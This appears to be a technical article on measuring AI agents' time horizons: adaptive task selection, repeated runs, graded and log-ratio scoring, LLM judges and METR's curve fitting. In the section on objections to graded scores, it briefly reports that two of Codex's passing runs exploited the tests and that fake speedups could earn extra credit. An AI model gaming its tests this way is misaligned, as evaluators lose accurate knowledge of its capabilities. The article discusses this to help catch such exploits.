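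If every large project could be split into small enough tasks, a model that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some copies would divide up the work and keep records, while others completed the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on large projects rely on an understanding of the whole that tickets and plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since AI agents are cheap and patient enough to document far more than human teams do. Some tasks would remain long, such as a mathematician's year of work on a hard conjecture.

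The word "consistently" matters because a project that takes one person a year contains about 25 parts of 80 hours each. If every part has to succeed and nobody repairs failures, a 50% chance of completing the project requires a 97% success rate on each part. A model with a 50% time horizon of 80 hours would succeed at only about half of them. Retrying failed parts would help, but repeated runs on METR's tasks usually have the same outcome. The relevant threshold is therefore a time horizon at a high success rate, or an ability to notice and fix mistakes.

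If every project longer than 80 human hours were only a chain of shorter parts that a capable model could check and repair, difficulty would stop rising with length beyond that point. A 1,000-hour project would be hardly more difficult than an 80-hour one, and a small improvement could move a model's horizon from 80 hours to 1,000. The lifetime calculation would also fail, because it treats every doubling of length as the same step in difficulty. A suite with tasks eight times as long as the best model's horizon might have almost no headroom. An evaluator can test for this by giving a model the parts of a long task separately. If the model solves the whole task about as often as it solves the hardest part, the extra length has added little difficulty.

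One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team of people would need. The school test takes one person 50 minutes but a team of 100 only 30 seconds, while the mathematician's problem might take a team almost as long as it takes one person. Adding parts to a task would therefore increase its measured length less than it does when one person is timed. But timing teams would cost far more than timing individuals, and the result would depend on how well each team divided the work.

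## Choosing which tasks to run

One run of a very long task can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so an evaluator may not want to run every task on every model. Many runs would be wasted on tasks that the model is almost certain to pass or fail. Adaptive selection avoids most of these runs by using the results so far to choose the next task. It requires a task bank, a stock of tasks whose difficulty is already known.

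### The adaptive-testing algorithm

Psychometricians developed the method for testing people. A printed exam gives everyone the same questions, so an able candidate spends much of it on easy ones, whereas a computer can choose the next question after each answer. An early name for this was tailored testing, and the usual name today is computerised adaptive testing. The steps are the same for an AI model:

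1. Start with a prior, a guess at the model's capability level with a standard deviation s.
2. Find the unused task that has the most information at the current estimate.
3. Run the model on that task.
4. Update the estimate and its standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error has reached its target or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

One way to update is to choose the level at which the prior probability times the probability of the observed results is highest. The prior then counts as extra information:

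standard error ≈ 1/√(1/s² + β²W), where W is the sum of p(1−p) over the tasks run so far

Suppose the bank has ten unrelated tasks, two each at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the slope is known to be 1. The evaluator guesses a time horizon of 4 hours with s = 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, which gives a 95% range from 13 minutes to 76 hours. Because the slope is the same for every task, the most informative task is always the one whose length is closest, as a ratio, to the estimated horizon.

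| Step | Task | Result | New estimate | Standard error | 95% interval, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 h | Success | 8.3 h | 1.23 | Factor of 11 |
| 2 | 8 h | Success | 14.5 h | 1.09 | Factor of 8.5 |
| 3 | 16 h | Failure | 9.5 h | 0.94 | Factor of 6.3 |
| 4 | 8 h | Success | 13.2 h | 0.86 | Factor of 5.4 |
| 5 | 16 h | Failure | 10.0 h | 0.79 | Factor of 4.7 |

The five runs provide 1.17 units of information about a model at the final estimate. The four one- and two-hour tasks, which the procedure skipped, would have added only 0.44 in total. The prior contributes another 0.44, so more than a quarter of the apparent precision comes from the initial guess.

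### Results on language models

Hofmann and colleagues call their version of this procedure Fluid Benchmarking. They estimated the difficulty and slope of each question from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks: ARC Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning). They then tested six other models, each at between 61 and 94 points in its training.

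The study used two main measures of quality. Rank distance is the gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same ability, so a small value indicates validity. Variation is how much the score changes between neighbouring points in training, relative to the model's overall progress.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 500 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 500 questions |
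|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated level | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated level | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, nearly all the gain in validity comes from estimating a level instead of counting correct answers. Adaptive selection mainly reduces noise, by about half. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking used one fiftieth as many questions as random selection and still had higher validity and less variation. It also largely avoided questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low slopes. In sessions of 100 MMLU questions, about one mislabelled question appeared per 100 adaptive sessions, compared with three per four random sessions.

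The length of the test varied when the procedure stopped at a set standard error instead of a set number of questions. For one model on HellaSwag, the procedure needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated their questions on many more models, between 3,467 and 4,680 per benchmark. Their procedure, ATLAS, uses between 30 and 500 questions per test. The table compares its results at a target standard error of 0.1 with those from 100 random questions. Errors in level are average distances from the estimate based on the whole bank, and errors in accuracy are in percentage points.

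| Benchmark | Questions in bank | Questions asked | Error in level, adaptive | Error in level, random | Error in accuracy, adaptive | Error in accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
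| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS used 89% to 99% fewer questions than each bank contains, and its estimates of capability level were at least as good as those from 100 random questions. Its estimates of raw accuracy were worse. On GSM8K, their error was 1.5 times that of the random sample, though ATLAS used 30 fewer questions. Adaptive selection is therefore less useful to an evaluator who only wants the score on the full benchmark than to one who wants a capability level.

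A model's estimated level and its accuracy can differ considerably. Two models that both answered 83.3% of WinoGrande correctly had estimated levels of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder questions. But across models, the correlation between level and accuracy was 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Between 23% and 31% of models moved more than ten places when ranked by level, though ten places is a small move among more than 3,000 models.

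The target standard error also looks optimistic. If it were accurate, the average error would be about 0.08, but on three of the five benchmarks it was 0.15 or more. Some models may have reached the 500-question limit before meeting the target, or the calculated standard errors may have been too small.

Calibration also becomes less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in level rose from 0.084 to 0.126. The calibration was still usable, but a frontier model may differ more from its predecessors than these later models did.

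### When the bank has few hard tasks

Choosing tasks well reduces the number of runs needed, but it cannot provide more information than the whole bank would at the model's level. As an example, an invented bank has 40 unrelated tasks, of which 16 take people 15 minutes, 12 take an hour, eight take 4 hours and four take 16 hours. The slope is again known to be 1, and there is no prior. The table shows the factor by which the 95% interval extends in each direction if the evaluator always runs the most informative tasks first.

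| Tasks run | Model with a 1 h horizon | Model with a 16 h horizon | Model with a 64 h horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| All 40 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

For the 16-hour model, the procedure uses up all the 16-hour tasks in four runs and then has to move to shorter ones. The last 16 runs barely narrow the interval. For the 64-hour model, 12 runs give almost the same precision as all 40, so selection saves 70% of the runs, but the estimate is still poor. If the target were a factor of 2, the procedure would run every task for either model without reaching it. These figures assume a known slope, and the estimates for the two stronger models would be worse if the slope were unknown.

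Poor calibration leaves even fewer useful questions at the hard end of the bank than there appear to be. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model answered correctly all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all the calibration models quickly reaches these questions, and the procedure then has no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly refitting the difficulties with results from new models.

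A simpler selection rule has the same weakness. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven agent benchmarks while mostly preserving the rankings. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only four of the 65 tasks fell in that range, and the rule failed.

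Choosing the hardest tasks worked much worse than choosing tasks from the middle range. The hardest tasks had an average rank correlation with the full benchmark of 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the middle range, because nearly all agents failed them. Hard tasks may still be useful for evaluating a frontier model, because the relevant pass rate is the one predicted for that model. Earlier agents' pass rates only show which tasks were informative about those agents, and Ndzomga warns that a large jump in capability can invalidate the selection.

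### Why selection is fragile at the extremes

The information formula treats each task's estimated difficulty as exact, so it gives almost zero when a model's ability is far from that estimate, even if the estimate could easily be wrong. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, measured how often this happens for 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks, answered by 12 models. The table gives the share of questions with less than 0.0001 units of information at five levels of model ability.

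| Position in the range of abilities | Difficulty treated as exact | Averaged over uncertain difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| 25th percentile | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Strongest model | 88.0% | 6.5% |

The averaged version calculates a task's information for many plausible difficulties and takes the mean. Suppose a task has a slope of 2 and an estimated difficulty 6 units above the model's level. Its information at that difficulty is about 0.00002, so a procedure that used only this estimate would never select it. But if the estimate has a standard error of 3 units, the task may well be much closer to the model's level, and its expected information is about 0.04, more than a thousand times as much.

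Averaging shows that a task with an uncertain difficulty may be worth trying, though it adds no information to the bank. It matters most for the hardest tasks, whose difficulties are the least certain, and it also changes which tasks come first. At the 75th percentile, the two ways of ranking questions had a correlation of −0.40, so questions near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

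It is less clear whether the averaged rule gives better results. Mandujano Reyes selected between 50 and 1,000 questions by each rule and compared the resulting model rankings with the ranking from all the questions. The averaged rule did better in eight of ten comparisons, but neither rule reliably beat random selection. The reference ranking came from the same fitted statistical model as the selections, so random subsets could easily recover it. The difficulties were also very uncertain because there were only 12 models. The study is good evidence that information calculated from exact difficulties is misleading at the extremes, but weak evidence for any particular replacement.

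The running estimate can cause a similar failure. A model that has passed every task so far has no finite maximum-likelihood level, and as the assumed level rises, the information from every task approaches zero. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports this failure for its own statistical model, whose scale has fixed end points. Selection became effectively random for test-takers at the boundary, and the error among high performers more than doubled. Using the posterior mean as the running estimate avoided the problem.

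A prior that is too narrow can end the test too early. If its standard deviation is s = 0.5, the standard error is already 0.5 before the model attempts any tasks, so a stopping rule of 0.5 would end the test immediately. For this reason, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also requires the estimate to have stabilised before testing stops. A wide prior is especially important for a new frontier model, because a guess based on its predecessors is likely to be too low.

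### Selecting agent runs that cost hours and money

None of these studies used tasks that take an agent days, so applying their methods to such tasks is partly extrapolation, though some parts of the methods have been tested on shorter tasks.

The most obvious change is to divide each task's information by its cost. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* with 65 models and 109,564 questions, measuring cost in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). They predicted scores on 112 sets of questions that the tested models had not attempted. Taking cost into account reduced the tokens needed for an average error of 7 percentage points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing only the questions that used the fewest tokens did not work well. The main analysis left out reasoning models, partly because they cost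 more to run.

The cost of running agents also varies widely. According to Ndzomga's figures, running one task in a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and its scaffold.

For time horizons, however, information per dollar can be a bad guide. Suppose a run's cost is proportional to the human time for the task, and an evaluator has run the earlier 50-task suite on a model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task then offers almost nine times as much information per dollar as a 16-hour one. But adding 20 more 16-hour tasks would narrow the interval from a factor of 5.2 each way to 3.0, while spending the same amount on 320 more 1-hour tasks would narrow it only to 4.7. Choosing tasks by information per dollar ignores the uncertainty in the slope. A better rule would treat the slope as unknown and compare whole batches of tasks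 by how much they are expected to reduce the variance of the horizon estimate per dollar, though this has not yet been tested on long agent tasks.

Choosing one task at a time also takes too long, since five consecutive runs of 19 days each would take more than three months. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, lists the extra time among the drawbacks of adaptive testing. Running tasks in parallel batches should lose little precision when the success curve is flat. With a slope of 0.6, a task four times too long or too short for the model still provides 85% of the maximum information. An evaluator could therefore run one batch with a wide range of task lengths, estimate the horizon, and choose a second batch with lengths around and above it.

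Fixed sets of tasks are simpler still. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares the options on a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The paper calibrates the methods on 287 runs and tests them on 287 later ones. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

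| Questions run | Random | Fixed set spread over difficulty | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |

With 50 questions, the adaptive rule that assumed a single ability had an error of 6.46 points, worse than the 4.41 points from random selection. The adaptive rule that assumed several abilities was the most accurate, but She and Lin deployed fixed sets anyway. Fixed sets can run in parallel, and because every version of the agent answers the same questions, developers can see which results changed. For a frontier evaluation, a reasonable compromise would be a core set of tasks that every model attempts, plus a batch chosen for the model's level.

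The core set should cover a range of difficulties. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing coding tasks only to maximise information tends to select ones that are too hard and too similar. The paper instead divides the tasks into difficulty bands and takes the most informative ones from each. Limiting the number of tasks per family would serve the same purpose in METR's suite.

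Selecting tasks by slope is also risky when results come from only a few models, because the information formula squares the slope, along with any error in it. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) estimated difficulties and slopes separately for translated versions of the same questions, and the difficulties agreed much better across languages than the slopes did. On a multilingual version of MMLU, half the questions, chosen by difficulty alone, ranked new models almost as the full set did, with a median correlation of 0.93. Using the slopes as well lowered the correlation to 0.83.

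Adaptive selection can also overuse a few very informative tasks. A fault in one of them then affects many models' estimates, and frequent use gives the tasks more chances to leak into training data. ATLAS reduces overuse by choosing at random among the five most informative questions, and two models typically shared 11% to 23% of their questions. That works in a bank of hundreds or thousands, but in the 40-task bank above, every strong model would get the same four 16-hour tasks. Avoiding this would require building more hard tasks.

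## Getting more information from each run

Adaptive selection cannot create hard tasks, so an evaluator who has only a few hard tasks needs to learn more from each one. The evaluator can run the same task several times, and can also record how good each result is instead of only whether it passed.

### What repeated runs add

The average score on a set of tasks varies for two reasons. Another selection of tasks might have suited the model better or worse, and the model might have had better or worse luck on the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With n unrelated tasks and K runs of each,

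variance of the average score = (B + C/K) / n

B is the variance of the model's true success rate across tasks. C is the variance of a single run's result around its task's true rate, averaged over the tasks. Repeating each task reduces only the contribution from C.

GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, where METR found about a third always solved, a third never and a third sometimes, give realistic values. Suppose the model solves the last third half the time. Its average success rate is then ½, and

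B = ⅓ × (1 − ½)² + ⅓ × (0 − ½)² + ⅓ × (½ − ½)² = 1/6

C = ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × ¼ = 1/12

With one run per task, the variance B + C is 1/4. With six runs, it is 1/6 + 1/72 = 13/72, or 72% as much. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by 15%. To get the same reduction with one run per task, the evaluator would need (1/4) ÷ (13/72) = 1.38 times as many tasks. Unlimited runs per task would still leave a variance of 1/6, which the evaluator could match with one run per task and only 50% more tasks.

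| Runs per task | Cut in standard error, GPT-5's pattern | Worth this many more tasks, GPT-5's pattern | Worth this many more tasks, evenly spread success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 29% | 80% |
| 6 | 15% | 38% | 125% |
| Unlimited | 18% | 50% | 200% |

The last column uses an example from Miller in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Repeats help far more there because few tasks are certain passes or failures. Agent tasks seem closer to GPT-5's pattern. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs each, differences between tasks make up 85–92% of the variance, compared with 86% for GPT-5's pattern after three runs.

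Repeats also reduce the number of tasks an evaluator needs for a given precision. For a model with a slope of 0.6, getting an interval of a factor of 2 each way took 89 unrelated tasks with one run each. If the model's results follow GPT-5's pattern, six runs of each task reduce that to about 64 tasks.

A common mistake is to count repeats as separate tasks. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks six times each and succeeds half the time overall. Treating the 120 outcomes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 9 percentage points each way. With GPT-5's pattern of results, the correct interval is about 19 points each way. The first interval is too narrow because a sixth success on a task the model always solves adds no evidence about other tasks. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 20 averages. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical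 model has a similar effect because it estimates how strongly runs of the same task correlate and gives less weight to each additional run.

How many runs are worth paying for depends on what a new task costs. The formula for the cheapest family size applies here too, with runs in place of variants. GPT-5's pattern implies a correlation of 2/3 between runs, so

cheapest number of runs per task = √(½ × cost of a new task / cost of a run)

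Six runs are therefore the best choice when a new task costs 72 times as much as a run, for example $3,600 compared with $50. If the suite will test many models, the evaluator should first divide each task's cost among them, which makes new tasks more attractive.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is not a substitute for repeating runs. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so it either always passes or always fails each question. C, the variance from randomness in the model's answers, falls to zero, but B, the variance in success rates across questions, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeats no longer help. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the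 success rates spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, zero temperature raises the average from 67% to 75%.

Repeats are more valuable for comparing two models on the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of B cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without repeats or task-by-task comparison, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A developer comparing versions of one model therefore has more reason to repeat runs than an evaluator estimating a single model's capability.

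### Scoring finer than pass or fail

Repeating a task that a model always passes adds no information, but using a graded score can. For example, if the task is to make a program at least twice as fast, a model that makes it 2.1 times as fast and one that makes it nine times as fast both pass, and a pass-or-fail score discards the difference. The speedup itself is a graded score, as is the score in a contest. Scoring milestones, such as loading the data, fitting a model and reaching a correct conclusion, can also separate models that all fail the full task.

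Psychometrics has models for such ordered scores. The graded response model treats a task as having several pass marks:

chance of reaching mark k = σ(a(θ − b_k))

Here θ is the model's capability level, a is the task's slope, and b_k is the level at which a model has an even chance of reaching mark k. With a single mark, the formula gives the ordinary pass-or-fail curve. The chance of a particular score is the chance of reaching its mark minus the chance of reaching the next one. Each score contributes the squared rate at which its probability changes with θ, divided by that probability, and the information is the sum of these contributions.

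The table compares a task that has one mark with the same task after adding two more marks, which are 2 and 4 log-odds units harder to reach. The slope is 1.

| Model's level above the first mark | Chance of passing the first mark | Information, one mark | Information, three marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.11 |

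For a model at the level of the first mark, the extra marks add little information. Even an infinitely fine score would provide only 0.33, a third more than one well-placed mark. But for a model that passes 98% of the time, three marks provide 15 times as much information as one. A graded score therefore mainly widens the range of models that a task can measure. Three marks on one task provide less information than three separate tasks with the same marks, which would together provide 0.46 at the middle level.

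The partial credit model instead compares each score with the one just below it. If δ_k is the level at which scores k and k − 1 are equally likely, the log odds of k over k − 1 are a(θ − δ_k). The information is then a² times the variance of the score, which is a²p(1 − p) when there are two possible scores. Other models handle continuous scores, and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing of language models to such scores.

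Data from people show that finer scoring can add a lot of information, but only if results fall in the intermediate categories. In *Measuring mind wandering with experience sampling during task performance*, people rated their attention on a six-point scale, and reducing the ratings to two categories cut the total information by 48%. *Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* reports the opposite for a seven-point questionnaire, where two categories fitted the data better because respondents rarely chose the middle points.

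### Re-scoring eight agent benchmarks

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (November 2026), Dong, Zhan and Hu tested how much of benchmark saturation comes from the scoring. They re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks and grouped the leading agents into tiers, within which results do not differ significantly. More tiers among the top ten mean a finer ranking.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the top ten agents solved 76–80% of the tasks and formed a single tier. The largest gap between agents next to each other in the ranking was 1.4 percentage points, but the statistical test needs a gap of about 6.3 points to detect a difference reliably. The benchmark's own tests are also too inaccurate to separate agents this close. When Dong and colleagues applied stricter tests to the top 30 agents, they rejected 17.7% of the median agent's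 passing solutions. This share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, with a typical spread of about 2 points, while the scores of neighbouring agents typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Correcting these errors reduced the leading tier from 23 of the 30 agents to five, so better tests change which agents belong at the top. But they do not settle the order of agents next to each other in the ranking. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 such pairs that had not been exactly tied, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. SWE-bench Verified gives no natural measure of how good a working bug fix is, so it needs both better tests and more tasks or runs.

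Five of the benchmarks had numerical results for each task, which allowed a direct comparison of scoring methods. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which there is always a better solution to find. SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune reward faster code, MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, and the fifth is METR's. The reference is a human or expert result or a standard program.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass or fail at the reference | Tiers, credit only up to the reference | Tiers, credit beyond the reference |
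|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The effect is largest on ALE-Bench. When the pass mark was the median human contestant's score, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten tied, although nearly half of all runs beat that score. Giving credit for results above the mark separated the top ten, while partial credit for results below it did not.

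Raising the pass mark worked less well than using several marks per task. With the contest winner's score as the mark, models released after 2025 split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task. With a mark chosen to separate the earlier models, the later ones tied. Using six marks per task separated the later models into three tiers, which is consistent with the information table.

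The score that Dong and colleagues recommend is a clipped log-ratio:

score = min(3, max(0, ln(J/J_base) / ln(J_ref/J_base)))

J is the measured quantity, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is the reference. An invalid result scores 0. If the baseline is the original speed and the reference is twice as fast, speedups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 times score 1, 2, 3 and 3. The score uses a logarithm because only logarithms continuously meet two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, and credit should add up when improvements combine, so that a 2× speedup followed by a 3× speedup earns as much as a 6× speedup.

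Without the logarithm, a few tasks dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of a linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score. The limit of 3 keeps tasks with weak references from dominating the score. One SWE-fficiency task had an expert speedup of 1.001, and without the limit it would have made up a third of the total score.

The evidence for graded scoring depends heavily on ALE-Bench, which has only 40 contests, so even its third tier is uncertain. On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the leaders, and finer scores did slightly worse. SWE-fficiency's official score is also continuous, but it puts all seven models in one tier because failed tasks dominate its average. METR's released scores do not go above the reference, so nobody outside METR can test graded scoring on them. Few of those runs beat the reference, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed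 nearly every run on four of the five RE-Bench problems, and scores above the pass mark could show how far it exceeded human performance on them.

Dong and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work in a command-line environment. The tests for 18 of its 89 tasks measure a quantity, compare it with a threshold, and then discard the measurement. The researchers used 13 of these tasks and changed the tests only to print the measurement. GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task three times. The 156 runs cost about $115.

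Opus 5, Astra and Gemini tied on pass-or-fail scores, but their printed quantities differed widely. On a portfolio-optimisation task that all three always passed, Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times and the others' was 1.3 times. On a task to recover a damaged neural network, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. These differences on single tasks are clearer than the overall ranking, where the quantities separated four of the six pairs of models and pass-or-fail scores separated three. The additional pair was no longer distinguishable when the analysis covered only passing runs.

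### Objections to graded scores

A run can reach many milestones without finishing the task. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a benchmark of long biological data analyses, 11.7% of 1,068 runs reached the correct final result, but all except two earned some credit on a rubric, a checklist of things a good solution should do. Even in the top tenth by rubric score, fewer than half the runs were correct. The two measures also favored different scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8, which had a slightly higher rubric score with one and a higher pass rate with another. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by giving zero to any run that fails the acceptance test. This also discards information from milestones on tasks that hardly any model finishes, so evaluators should report milestone scores next to the pass rate, as a measure of partial progress.

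Weights chosen by hand can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose a task has two preparatory steps worth one point each and a final result worth two. Model A completes only the preparation on every task and scores 50%. Model B fully completes 45% of the tasks and no steps of the others, so it scores 45%. If the final result is worth three points instead, A drops to 40% and B leads. An evaluator can check whether a ranking holds under reasonable changes to the scoring. On ALE-Bench, changing the limit on the log-ratio score from 3 to 2, or removing it, did not change the number of tiers among the later models. A statistical model can instead estimate the value of each step from the data, but this requires results from many models.

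Scoring by measured quantities also favours optimisation tasks. In samples totalling 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench, Dong and colleagues found none whose test compared a quantity with a threshold. If only optimisation tasks can earn extra credit, a model that is unusually good at optimisation will look more capable in general than it is. This is a real danger for METR's suite, where Opus 4.6's estimated horizon already depends heavily on RE-Bench. Evaluators can restate some other tasks around a quantity, as SWE-fficiency does for work on existing software, but many tasks have no natural quantity to measure, so it is safer to report the extra credit separately from the time horizon.

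A score without a low cap also increases the reward for cheating. An exploit that fakes a thousandfold speedup earns one pass under pass-or-fail scoring, but up to three times the reference score under the log-ratio. Strict validity checks therefore matter more with graded scores. However, the printed numbers can help reviewers spot exploits. Two of Codex's passing runs in the Terminal-Bench experiment had exploited the tests, and both stood out because of their unusual values.

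### Work that needs a judge

Programs often can't measure the quality of research plans, explanations and designs, so a person or another model has to score them. The scoring method can change the result. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when reviewers assess their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Open-ended tasks can also fail to distinguish between models when all of them do poorly. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which put an upper limit on the models' ability but didn't show which model had come closest to designing a useful one.

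Judges add two kinds of error. One is random disagreement, whose effect shrinks as more judges score each piece of work. The other is a shared tendency, such as preferring long answers, which remains however many runs they score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this distinction for language-model evaluations in general. Averaging reduces errors from the choice of tasks, the wording of prompts and chance, but reducing errors from the scoring method requires using several scoring methods.

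A change of judge can look like a change in capability. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce research papers and scores them with a weighted rubric. According to *AgentTime* (2026), the benchmark's published results used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, while *AgentTime* used o3 during its runs and GPT-6 Luna for its table of scores. To compare new scores with old ones, an evaluator needs to rescore both sets of work with the same judge.

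The graded response model can also test the judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats the quality of a piece of work as the ability and each wording of the judge's instructions as a test item. The wordings include a paraphrase and versions with a typing error or an extra line break. If the quality needed for a given rating shifts between wordings, the judge is adding error unrelated to the work. Dong and colleagues exclude language models from scoring altogether, though they use them to help write the tests.

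Judges can extract information from runs that a saturated benchmark scores identically. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave judges only the transcripts of correctly solved tasks and used their verdicts to predict models' performance on harder ones. The tasks covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and a task counted as easy if the three best earlier models had all solved it. For 16 newer models, comparing transcripts in pairs reduced the squared prediction error to less than a fifth of the baseline's. Scoring transcripts one at a time did not significantly beat the baseline.

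That baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models. The method was also unreliable when new kinds of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and in mathematics and science pairwise judging failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten test periods. Hiding the models' written reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models often withhold that reasoning, so an outside evaluator may be unable to use the method on the strongest models.

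## Fitting the estimate and reporting its uncertainty

After scoring every run, the evaluator turns the scores into an estimate and an interval. When a suite has many tasks above and below a model's level, most sensible analyses give similar answers. When a model is near the suite's ceiling, the choice of analysis can change the estimate by a factor of two, and a handful of tasks can determine the upper end of the interval. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is a well-documented example.

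### The fitted curve

METR chooses the horizon h and the slope β that maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the model's success rate on a task, p is the chance of success the curve predicts, and w is 1/√n for a task in a family of n. Because S is a rate, a task run eight times counts no more than a task run once. METR fits a separate curve to each model, so one model's results do not affect another's horizon.

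A family of n tasks has a total weight of √n. Under the earlier formula for dependent tasks, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), this corresponds to a correlation of 1/(1 + √n), which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.2 for a family of 16. The rule therefore assumes that tasks in larger families are less alike. METR found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the weights also affect what the estimate describes. Weighting all tasks equally gives performance on a randomly chosen task, while weighting all families equally gives performance on a task from a randomly chosen family. METR's square-root weighting is a compromise between these two approaches.

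Until 3 March 2026, METR's software did not maximise this log-likelihood alone. It maximised

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10

Statisticians use this kind of penalty, called regularisation, to keep parameters from taking extreme values when data are scarce. Here it made every curve slightly too flat, so β was too small. The earlier formula, ln h = m + c/β, shows how this affects the horizon. In it, m is the centre of the informative tasks on the log scale and c is the model's log odds of success there. A strong model succeeds more than half the time at the centre, so c is positive and a smaller β raises the horizon. For a weak model, c is negative and a smaller β lowers the horizon.

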